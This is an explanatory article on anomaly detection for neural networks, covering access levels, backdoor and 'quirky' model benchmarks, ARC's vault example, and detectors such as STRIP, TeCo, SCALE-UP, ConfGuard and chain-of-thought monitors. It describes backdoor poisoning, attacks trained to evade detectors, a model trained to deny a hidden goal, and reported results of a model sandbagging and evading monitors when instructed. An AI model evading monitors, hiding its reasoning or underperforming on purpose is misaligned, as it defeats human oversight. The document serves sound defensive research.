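# What a neural network anomaly detector may inspect: outputs, activations, gradients and weights

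## Background: anomaly detectors and the levels of access

An anomaly detector for a neural network is a program that monitors the network as it runs and flags inputs on which the network behaves unusually or reaches its answer in an unusual way. The idea comes from quality control. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the example of a widget factory. Nobody at the factory knows exactly what a bad widget looks like, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures every widget and holds back any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

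Anomaly detectors for neural networks differ in what they measure. Behavioural anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that the network produced for an unusual reason, even when the output looks ordinary.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* posed the mechanistic problem in 2022 with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap it for a good fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. In general, there is a function f, a set of inputs on which its value varies for normal reasons, and a new input x\*. The problem is to determine how much of the gap between f(x\*) and the average value of f those normal reasons explain. Whether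 an input is strange or innocuous does not determine whether the model handles it normally.

ARC looked for a mathematical definition of a "reason". In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues proposed working in parallel, building progressively harder benchmarks and better detectors for them. They conceded that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani still saw no principled way to tell whether an output came from normal or anomalous processing.

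### One input through a small network

Take a mail filter with two inputs: the number of links in a message, and the number of earlier messages from the same sender. A message arrives with two links from someone who has written once before. The network multiplies these inputs by its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and adds up the products to get a value for each of two hidden units:

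- h1 = (1 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 1
- h2 = (0.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 2

If a sum comes out negative, the unit's value is zero. The values of h1 and h2 are the network's activations. They change from message to message, while the weights stay the same. A further layer of weights turns the activations into a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer:

- spam = (2 × h1) + (0.5 × h2) = 3
- not spam = (0 × h1) + (1 × h2) = 2

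A standard formula, the softmax, converts the two logits into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Those are the output, though the user may see only the word "spam".

A large language model does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about eight billion weights. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick tokens and make text.

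A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. In the mail filter, a small rise in h1 raises the spam probability by about 0.39 times as much, and a small rise in h2 lowers it by about 0.10 times as much. Gradients also measure the effect of changing a weight. If the weight from links to h1 goes from 1 to 1.01, the spam probability goes from 0.731 to 0.739. Training uses gradients of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A detector can compute these gradients on a trained network.

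### The detection task

Jenner and colleagues describe the task in terms of a model, a set of trusted inputs and a stream of untrusted inputs. The model's behaviour on the trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, while the untrusted inputs may be normal or anomalous. The detector gives each untrusted input an anomaly score and flags those that score above a threshold. Suppose that h1 averages 1 over the trusted messages, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the score is the number of standard deviations from that average. A new message with h1 = 3 then scores 4, so a detector with a threshold of 3 flags it.

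The untrusted inputs are not labeled as normal or anomalous. If they were, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning, and one could train a classifier on the two groups. But such a classifier learns anomalies that have already been found, and the detector is also meant to catch anomalies that nobody has found yet. Keenan and colleagues note that a defender who has collected some known anomalies can also score new inputs by their resemblance to those.

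If the trusted set contains anomalies, the detector will treat them as normal. Xu explicitly assumed a clean set when talking to Filan, and concluded that a detector with a million clean examples from the same distribution as the later inputs can flag everything new and still raise false alarms only about once in a million inputs. This no longer holds if the distribution of inputs changes. For example, if every trusted input dates from before 2023, a detector that flags everything new will flag every input in 2024, harmless or not.

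### What the detector may reach

An access level is what the detector may read or do with the model.

| Access level | What the detector may do | In the mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| Output access | Receive what the model returns: text, a label, or a probability for each option | "Spam", or 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Query access | Also run the model on inputs of its own choosing and receive the outputs | 0.38 for the same message without links |
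| Activation access | Read the numbers that the layers compute for an input | h1 = 1, h2 = 2 |
| Gradient access | Compute how an output or loss responds to a small change in an input, activation or weight | 0.39 for h1 |
| Weight access | Hold the full model and read, change or retrain it | All eight weights |

Weight access includes everything above it in the table, since whoever holds the model can run it and compute its activations and gradients. Query access includes output access. The levels in the middle of the table don't always include the ones above them. For example, a company might pass a detector the activations for each customer request but never let it submit its own requests. Gradients can reveal activations, since the gradient of the spam logit with respect to the weight on h1 is the value of h1. Gradients with respect to the input don't necessarily reveal as much.

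Many papers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access instead, but define them differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing queries and analysing the outputs, which the table calls query access. Grey-box access adds limited internal information such as activations or sampling probabilities, and white-box access is full access, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly the same scheme but counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and system prompts but no model internals. Its white-box access includes the training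 data, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) typically leaves out. The term "grey-box" therefore doesn't specify what a detector can inspect, so anyone comparing detectors has to check what each one received.

Levels of access also differ in whether a detector may change the model's internal values or only read them. In the mail filter, reading h1 = 1 shows that the unit is active. Setting h1 to zero and running the rest of the computation drops the spam probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and flips the label, which shows that the answer depended on that unit. The gradient gives a rough estimate of this effect without the intervention, predicting a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.27. With query access alone, a detector can intervene only on the input. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction between a grey-box evaluator, which may observe activations, and a white-box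 evaluator, which may also change them.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider may run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Most detectors would work as well with this access as with their own copy of the weights.

The levels above describe access to the model. Casper and colleagues call information about training and deployment "outside-the-box" access, and a detector may have one kind of access without the other. Keenan and colleagues assume a defender who receives the trained weights and a small trusted set but knows nothing about the training data. Conversely, someone with only output access may have a large trusted set, gathered by checking the model's answers on familiar inputs.

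### Backdoors and quirky models

To test a detector, researchers need inputs where they know the model reasoned abnormally. They cannot reliably obtain models that deceive on their own, so they build substitutes.

The most common substitute is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone inserts into a model. A particular input feature, called the trigger, activates it, and without the trigger the model behaves as usual. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because it detects the features of an airplane or because the image contains a small checkerboard pattern. An attacker can insert such a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data. ARC recommended backdoors as a test because they provide two clearly different mechanisms, even in tiny models, and make it easy to see whether a method works. To make the test hard, ARC suggested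 that the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

Quirky models replace the secret trigger with a change of persona. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of true-or-false style questions. The models learn to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. Under Bob's rule in the addition set, a sum counts as true only if its first digit is one too high. Given 23 + 45 = 78, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Given 23 + 45 = 90, it should answer "false" for both, but it should use a different rule for each.

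The trusted set holds only easy Alice questions, and the detector must separate hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. This reflects a real difficulty, since people can vouch for a model's answers only on questions they can check. In the original design, every anomalous prompt contained a name absent from the trusted set, so the detector could succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. To prevent this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names. Their trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names, and their test set uses the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like ones. Detection became harder on most of the question sets they compared.

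Both substitutes are imperfect because each uses a model trained to misbehave, whereas Jenner and colleagues worry most about a model that misbehaves for the first time after deployment, without such training. Johnston and colleagues add that their own tasks and triggers are simple.

### When the detector judges, and from what

Runtime detection means judging whether a model is handling a given input abnormally. To inspect a model at rest, a defender looks for hidden behaviour without being given an input that triggers it. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in inspection at rest, entrants receive a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor, or reconstruct the trigger. ARC expected runtime detection to be "radically easier" because the defender already has the suspicious input. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues chose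 to study runtime detection because earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable at rest, even for a defender with a complete description of the model.

Runtime detectors differ in the data they may learn from. An online detector must evaluate each new input using only the trusted set. An offline detector may also learn from the whole batch of test inputs. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, specifies that an offline detector is told which inputs are trusted and which are test inputs, but not which test inputs are anomalous. Offline detection suits settings where a few failures are tolerable and the operator can improve the detector as failures accumulate. Johnston and colleagues point out that only the online setting is a fair test when the first failure could be a disaster.

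### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector gives two anomalous messages scores of 9 and 4, and two normal messages scores of 5 and 1. Of the four possible pairs of one anomalous and one normal message, the anomalous message scores higher in three (9 against 5, 9 against 1 and 4 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75.

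Mallen and colleagues report AUROC because calculating it doesn't require a threshold, but an operator still has to choose one. In the example, a threshold of 6 catches one anomaly with no false alarms, while a threshold of 3 catches both anomalies but also flags a normal message. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing one may be hard when the trusted examples are easy and the inputs to judge are not.

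Johnston and colleagues also report AUROC separately for test questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give different answers and for those where the rules give the same answer, as with 23 + 45 = 90.

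## Why outputs alone may not reveal an abnormal reason

The statement 23 + 45 = 90 is false under both Alice's rule and Bob's, so a detector that receives only the answer "false" cannot distinguish which rule the model used. In ARC's vault example, two cases also produce the same output, and one of them is a theft.

In the vault example, people use the model to choose plans for protecting the diamond, picking plans after which the model predicts that the diamond will still appear on camera. That prediction is very specific because it covers millions of pixels and the views from different cameras have to agree. ARC therefore expects there to be an explanation of why the model makes it so regularly on the trusted inputs. If the model works like a physics simulation, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if a robber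 swaps in a fake between two video frames, because the atoms have changed and the picture looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC suspects that whenever a robber steals the diamond and the picture still looks undisturbed, it does so for a different reason than normal.

A model may hold information that its outputs don't show. The prediction model in ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* represents facts that are not visible on camera, such as that someone has tampered with the camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where a diamond is safe with one where a hacked camera hides its theft. The model predicts identical pictures for both. In both worlds, a program that works out what a person would conclude from the pictures will report that the diamond is still there, while a program that translates the model's internal prediction of events will report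 this only when the diamond is safe.

In a talk, Eric Neyman, a theoretical researcher at ARC, describes a toy example from OpenAI in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to move in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. But Neyman argues in *Heuristic Arguments* that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit gaps in any such oversight, and then "almost by assumption" the observations cannot separate success from tampering. He expects the activations to differ systematically between the two cases, because the system is working on a different problem in each. He offers this as an intuition, without a proof.

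### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

ARC defines an outlier by how the function f handles an input, and a model can handle an unusual input in the usual way. In the interview with Filan, Xu described a model that has learned to add two numbers and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If the model adds them with the same algorithm, Xu would not want a detector to flag the input.

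Filan proposed a model that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over on day 50. Xu further assumed that its training covers only the first 40 days. The input on day 50 is a date like any other, but Xu argued that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so that explanation no longer applies. A detector could flag this without anyone recognising the output as harmful.

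Many inputs in deployment differ somewhat from the training data, as awestover points out in *MAD Agenda*, so a detector that flagged all of them would be useless. Looking for strange outputs instead would not be enough, because training already penalises outputs that look bad. The cases that worry awestover most have outputs that look normal or even good, for example because the model has tampered with a sensor.

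### One prediction with two possible reasons

A small version of the vault makes it possible to compare the access levels on the same pair of inputs. A model receives raw video and infers two facts from it:

- d is 1 if the diamond is in place and 0 if it is not.
- s is 1 if someone has put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and 0 if not.

The model then predicts y, which is 1 if the camera will show a diamond:

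y = d + s − ds

y equals 1 if either fact is true, and the last term keeps it at 1 when both are. Suppose the model infers d from slight changes in how light falls in the room, and s from a faint line at the edge of the picture where the screen ends. Few viewers would notice either cue. In the trusted videos d = 1 and s = 0, while in the tampered video d = 0 and s = 1.

| What the detector obtains | Trusted video | Tampered video |
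|---|---|---|
| Output y | 1 | 1 |
| Output after covering the edge of the picture | 1 | 0 |
| Activations (d, s) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient of y with respect to (d, s) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weights | A path from s to y | The same path |

A detector with only output access can't distinguish the two videos. A detector with query access can submit an edited video with the edge of the picture covered, which hides the line and sets s to 0. The prediction for the tampered video then drops to 0, because the light in the room still indicates that the diamond is gone. The trusted video has no line to hide, so its prediction doesn't change.

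A detector with access to activations can easily detect the difference if it has a record of their values on the trusted videos. The second activation was 0 on every trusted video and is now 1. The detector doesn't need to know that this activation stands for a screen.

The gradient gives the rate at which y changes with each input, which is 1 − s for d and 1 − d for s. On a trusted video these rates are 1 and 0, so the prediction depends only on the diamond. On the tampered video they are 0 and 1, so the prediction depends only on the screen. The gradient therefore comes closer to revealing the reason for the output, because it shows which fact the output currently responds to.

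Someone who reads the weights can find the path from s to y before any theft takes place and conclude that a screen would be enough to produce a 1. But the weights are the same for both videos, so one has to run the model on a particular video to find out whether the path is responsible for that prediction.

Real networks have thousands of unlabelled activations rather than two labelled ones. Still, Johnston and colleagues found that activations can separate Alice's cases from Bob's even when both rules give the same correct answer. Their best detector compared the activations on the test batch with those on the trusted set. On questions where the two rules agree, it reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral 7B and 0.806 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.964 and 0.766 on questions where they disagree. Agreement between the rules therefore lowered the score slightly on Mistral and not at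 all on Llama. It is less clear that the detector picked up the rule itself. Fine-tuning had taught the models to distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like names, so the activations may differ between the two kinds of name even if the model doesn't go on to use a different rule.

### Networks that compute the same function

More generally, a detector that sees only outputs cannot distinguish two networks that return the same output for every possible input, however many queries it sends. It chooses its first query before receiving any answer, so it sends the same query to both networks and gets the same answer. Each later query can depend only on earlier answers, so it is also the same for both. The detector ends up with identical records and must give the two networks the same score. If it makes random choices, this holds for each set of choices it could make.

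Let F be a network that adds two numbers. G also adds two numbers, but it first checks whether they are 23 and 45 and, if so, returns a stored 68. Both networks always give the right sum. On the input 23 + 45, G uses a branch that it uses for no other input, while F adds as usual. A detector that works only from inputs and outputs must flag both networks on this input or neither, so it is wrong about one of them.

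The argument matters even though G never gives a wrong answer, because a similar one applies to networks that do. A backdoor that changes the output for some input makes the network's function different from a clean network's, so the strict argument no longer applies. But a detector can send only a limited number of queries, and the same reasoning covers any two networks that agree on those queries. One of awestover's examples is a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. Nobody is likely to find that behaviour by trying inputs. At runtime the defender is better off, because the input with the factors has already arrived and the detector can vary it.

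Networks with equal outputs and different internals are also common. In the mail filter, doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. For the example message, h1 rises from 1 to 2, the spam logit is (1 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 3 as before, and the filter still applies the same rule. Keenan and colleagues mention the general point that data alone does not determine the parameters of models such as neural networks. This weakens the case for internal access, because internals can differ even when the networks do not differ in any way that matters.

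### Whether the name refers to the target or the tool

Many descriptions of mechanistic anomaly detection treat access to a model's internals as part of the method. Johnston and colleagues write that they use "internal model features" to identify anomalies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the method as a use of a model's internals and states that it mainly requires better ways to decompose a network into individual mechanisms.

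Jenner reads the name differently, to mean detecting mechanistic anomalies rather than detecting any kind of anomaly by mechanistic means. The word "mechanistic" then describes what the detector looks for and leaves its method open. Jenner and colleagues' definition of the task fits this reading, since it doesn't require the detector to read any activations.

The experiments on quirky models support Jenner's reading. Johnston and colleagues tried one detector that rephrases the prompt and measures how far the model's answer shifts. It only needs to query the model, but like their other detectors, it is meant to find the prompts on which the model follows Bob's rule. A detector that reads activations but succeeds by flagging unfamiliar names, as the original version of the task allowed, is detecting unusual inputs despite its internal access. The kind of access therefore affects how much evidence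 about reasons a detector can obtain, but does not determine whether the detector is mechanistic or behavioural.

### What queries can expose

Covering the edge of the picture was enough to expose the screen, and the same approach works on some language-model behaviours. ARC lists several behaviours that a model could produce by either of two mechanisms. In one, a character in a story gives a wrong answer to a factual question. The model may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be able to but be portraying a character who is ignorant or lying. The story alone may not show which, but anyone with query access can ask the model the same question outside the story. If the model answers correctly, inability is unlikely to explain the character's wrong answer.

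In another of ARC's examples, a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. It may do so because it believes the first or because it believes the second, just as y can be 1 because of d or because of s. Asking about each proposition separately would probably show which, although the model might process the separate questions differently from the combined one.

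A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested a harder test. Someone searches for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then adds the string to the problem 78 + 92. The answer is correct with or without the string. The person who replied agreed that the string seems to produce the answer for a different reason, "given that it doesn't vary with the input". A detector could establish this by keeping the string and changing the problem. The person added that when the string leads to the correct answer, it may be hard to know to what extent, if any, the anomalous mechanism is present, since nobody understands how such strings work.

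Querying a model with edited inputs is harder in practice than in the vault example. There, the detector covered the edge of the picture because the example specified where the line was. A real detector has to choose among an enormous number of possible edits, and an edited input may be so odd that the model handles it differently.

Asking a model about its reasons is even less reliable. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a language model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having a hidden goal. It kept denying this under aggressive questioning and admitted the goal only when the questioner gave a password. FAR.AI concludes that if a model always denies a secret goal, its outputs may contain no evidence for a monitor to find. The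 experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because someone could find the repeated "incidentally" by comparing the model's physics answers with its other answers.

### When internal access misleads

A plain activation detector can raise a false alarm when the model is doing nothing new. Suppose the mail filter receives a message with 40 links from someone who has written once before. Then h1 = 39, while the trusted messages averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the detector from the mail-filter example gives the message a score of 76. But the network has multiplied and added as it always does, only with larger numbers, as in Xu's case.

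An activation may also be new and have no effect on the output. A second vault model infers both d and s but predicts only whether the diamond is in place, so y = d. A guard puts a screen in front of the camera while the diamond is safe. The activation for s is 1 for the first time, and an activation detector flags the video. The gradient is still (1, 0), as on every trusted video, because this model's prediction never depends on the screen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* draws a similar distinction. Current methods of sparse dictionary learning, which split activations into many features, identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

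The gradient can mislead too. If the original model, with y = d + s − ds, receives a video in which the diamond is in place and the screen is up, both components of the gradient are 0, because either fact is enough to keep y at 1 when the other changes slightly. A detector would register the difference from the trusted gradient, (1, 0), but it could not determine from the gradient which fact the prediction depends on.

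Neyman gives two reasons why simply looking for outliers among the activations may fail. One is that a naive method treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. This equal weighting can be arbitrary. In the rescaled mail filter, doubling h1 doubles its raw distance from the trusted average without changing what the filter does.

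Neyman's other reason is that the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations. Suppose three activations take the values 1 or −1, and the trusted inputs produce (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A new input produces (−1, −1, −1). Each value and each pair of values has occurred before, but the product of all three was 1 on every trusted input and is now −1. A detector that checks activations one at a time or in pairs will miss this.

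Even a detector that identifies reasons correctly can flag harmless behaviour. ARC lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the clever defence is as new as the tampering, and the detector may flag both. Xu wants to require that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason while allowing it to be in the vault for any reason. The detector would then have to check only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the picture, and ARC has no settled method for isolating that part.

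### How much of the claim survives

Outputs can't reveal an abnormal reason when they are the same as the outputs for a normal reason, but they might when they differ. If the vault model returned a probability instead of 1, it might return 0.99 for the diamond and 0.93 for the screen, and a detector could use the difference. Returning more information makes such differences more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and a system that is trying to avoid detection may remove them.

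The claim is weaker for query access. Queries can in principle expose any mechanism that changes how the output depends on the input, including every backdoor that changes an output. They cannot expose a difference that exists only inside the network, like the stored 68. An operator who only needs the sums to be right can ignore such a difference, but one who wants to know whether the model has registered a theft may not be able to, because that fact may never affect what the model returns.

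Internal access therefore makes some abnormal reasons detectable and others much easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will find them. ARC's discussion of the ELK prize describes an extreme case, in which a program is obfuscated so thoroughly that having its code is no more useful than being able to run it. Many researchers consider it plausible that this can be done. If a network were built that way, a detector with all the weights could learn no more about the network's reasons than it could from queries.

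## Building a detector from outputs and queries

People who use a commercial model through an online interface usually can't inspect its activations or weights, so their detector has to work from what the interface returns, which may be only a label. When the mail filter labels a message "spam", a detector that can't send its own queries can do little more than compare that label with a second filter's, or with the labels the first filter gave to similar messages in the trusted set. A mismatch may reveal a wrong label, but not its cause.

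### A second model that reads the transcript

Text output contains more to examine than a label, and the usual detector for it is another language model, called a monitor. The monitor receives a transcript of the user's request, the model's answer and, if the model uses tools such as a browser, a record of each action. Its instructions describe suspicious behaviour, and it returns a score that the operator compares with a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes misalignment monitoring of every external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

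A monitor of this kind doesn't need a trusted set, because its instructions and training determine what it treats as normal. But it can flag only what looks wrong to a reader, and the vault model's prediction that the camera will show a diamond looks normal.

A detector that reads outputs has a better chance if the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Suppose the vault model wrote, "There is a line at the edge, so this is probably a screen, and the camera will show a diamond." A monitor could then flag the theft from the text alone. In an OpenAI paper with 13 evaluations, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only the actions, according to a secondary source, Winsome Marketing.

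Written reasoning is still an output. The model generates it token by token, and it may not describe the computation that determines the answer. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, a 2025 paper by Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI found that Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports control scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it suggests that the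 risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed, not how often it evades monitoring unprompted. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on the reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

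Future results may be worse than current ones. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it does more of its computation without producing text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and developing it further, until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque.

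For now, a monitor can treat an admission in the reasoning as a strong reason to flag, but it should give much less weight to the absence of an admission.

### Confidence scores

If the interface returns probabilities, the simplest anomaly score is based on the highest one, which is the model's confidence in its answer. The mail filter's confidence in "spam" was 0.73. If its confidence on trusted messages is usually above 0.95, a detector could flag this message as unusually hard for the filter to classify.

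A related score uses all the probabilities. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. For the mail filter's 0.73 and 0.27, it is 0.84 bits out of a possible 1.

Low confidence is a poor guide to whether a network produced its output for abnormal reasons, because its confidence can be very high even when the input is very strange. The message with 40 links produces logits of 88.5 for "spam" and 21 for "not spam", so the filter's confidence in "spam" is almost total, although no trusted message resembled this one. A backdoor can also make a model more confident than usual, since the attacker has trained it to give one particular response.

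*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector for language models from this overconfidence. Suppose an attacker alters 10% of a set of 10,000 training examples so that they all end in the same malicious sentence, then trains a model on the set three times. That sentence appears 3,000 times during training, while each clean example appears only three times. The model learns the sentence so well that, once it starts writing it, it gives nearly all the probability to the sentence's next token at every step. In ordinary text, the model's confidence drops wherever several words could follow.

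ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens that the model gave a probability above 0.99, and resets the count whenever a token falls short. If the count exceeds ten, it stops the output and flags the input. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models with about seven to eight billion weights, using five ways of triggering the backdoor. In the main experiment, the malicious sentence was a command that downloads and runs a program. ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered inputs in most settings, with very few false alarms. A cruder baseline compared each sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, with the perplexities of clean sentences. On one set of questions, it caught 89% of triggered inputs on average but also flagged more than half of the clean ones.

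ConfGuard needs no trusted set or extra queries, but it depends on the backdoor making the model output a fixed text. It would probably also raise false alarms when a model reproduces harmless memorised text, such as a standard software licence.

CleanGen, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compared with theirs, looks for tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a second, clean model does. The clean model gives the detector a reference probability for each token, but the operator has to find one that divides text into tokens the same way.

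### Perturbing an image and watching the answer

Query access lets a detector test what an answer depends on. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential detector built on this idea. Gao, Xu and colleagues observed that a typical backdoor trigger works on any image, so it should keep working even after heavy changes to the rest of the image, while a normal prediction should change.

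Their illustration uses handwritten digits. Acting as the attacker, they stamped a small square on the bottom-right corner of 600 training images and labelled them all "7". The resulting model reads clean digits correctly but almost always reads a digit with the square as a 7. To check a new image, STRIP works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the image and blend each with a different clean image from a held-out set.
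2. Run the copies through the model and collect the probabilities for each.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average the N results.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Take an image of an 8, with and without the square, and four copies of each. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Blended with a | Clean 8 | Entropy | 8 with the square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
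| 5 | 0.60 for "5", 0.40 for "8" | 0.97 | 0.99 for "7", 0.01 for "8" | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.75 for "3", 0.25 for "8" | 0.81 | 0.99 for "7", 0.01 for "3" | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.90 for "0", 0.10 for "8" | 0.47 | 0.98 for "7", 0.02 for "0" | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.60 for "8", 0.40 for "7" | 0.97 | 1.00 for "7" | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.81 | | 0.08 |

The operator sets the threshold using only clean images. Suppose their average entropies follow a normal distribution with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.20. An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean images sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.33. Of the two images, only the one with the square falls below this threshold.

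Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for each copy. If the model had given a probability of 0.99 to a different digit for each copy of the clean 8, the average entropy would be 0.08 and STRIP would flag the image, even though its label kept changing. One could instead compute the entropy of the labels across the copies. The four copies of the clean 8 get four different labels, so the entropy is 2 bits, while the copies with the square all get "7", so the entropy is 0. This version also works when the interface returns only labels.

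STRIP caught nearly all the triggered images in its original tests, and Gao and colleagues then tried to defeat it. They added blended images containing the trigger to the training set and labeled them randomly to make the model's predictions on such blends vary. Triggered images then had about the same entropy as clean ones. But the entropy of the clean images had risen above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so examining clean images would still give an operator reason to distrust the model.

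Two later detectors replace the blending and need only labels. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which applies 15 common kinds of image corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The anomaly score is the standard deviation of these levels. A clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3 for four kinds of corruption, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A trigger may keep working under some kinds and fail under others, so an image containing one might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.3. TeCo needs no clean images, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.943 over seven attacks and five image datasets.

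Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade TeCo, and concluded that evasion makes the attack less effective. Their results only partly support this. For one attack with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while the backdoor still worked on 92% of triggered images, down from 97%. The same evasion failed on two other sets of images, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

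SCALE-UP (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, capping them at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of the five brightened images that keep the original label. A clean image might keep it once, for a score of 0.2, while a triggered image might keep it every time, for a score of 1. Images of some classes naturally keep their label more often than others, and the operator can correct for this with a few clean images of each class. On a standard set of small photographs, this correction raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.933. An attacker who trained the model to give brightened triggered images their true labels reduced the AUROC to 0.467, but even light random noise then often disabled the trigger.

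### Querying a language model

Keenan and colleagues describe all three detectors as specific to vision models. Words can't be blended like pixels, but Gao and colleagues suggested replacing some words at random and checking whether the prediction stays the same. This makes sense for a text classifier, but a chatbot has no fixed set of labels, and its answers should change with the question even when a backdoor is active.

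Rephrasing changes a prompt's wording but keeps its meaning. Johnston and colleagues tried a rephrasing detector on the quirky models, using a prompt that gives the question, adds "One answer is no" and repeats the question. The detector did little better than guessing, probably because Bob's rule, like Alice's, computes its answer from the question. STRIP finds predictions that don't depend on most of the input, and Bob's rule doesn't produce any.

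A detector can also resample, sending the same prompt several times. A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated answers give an estimate of probabilities that the interface doesn't return. The estimate is rough for small samples. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, the refusal rate in ten samples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

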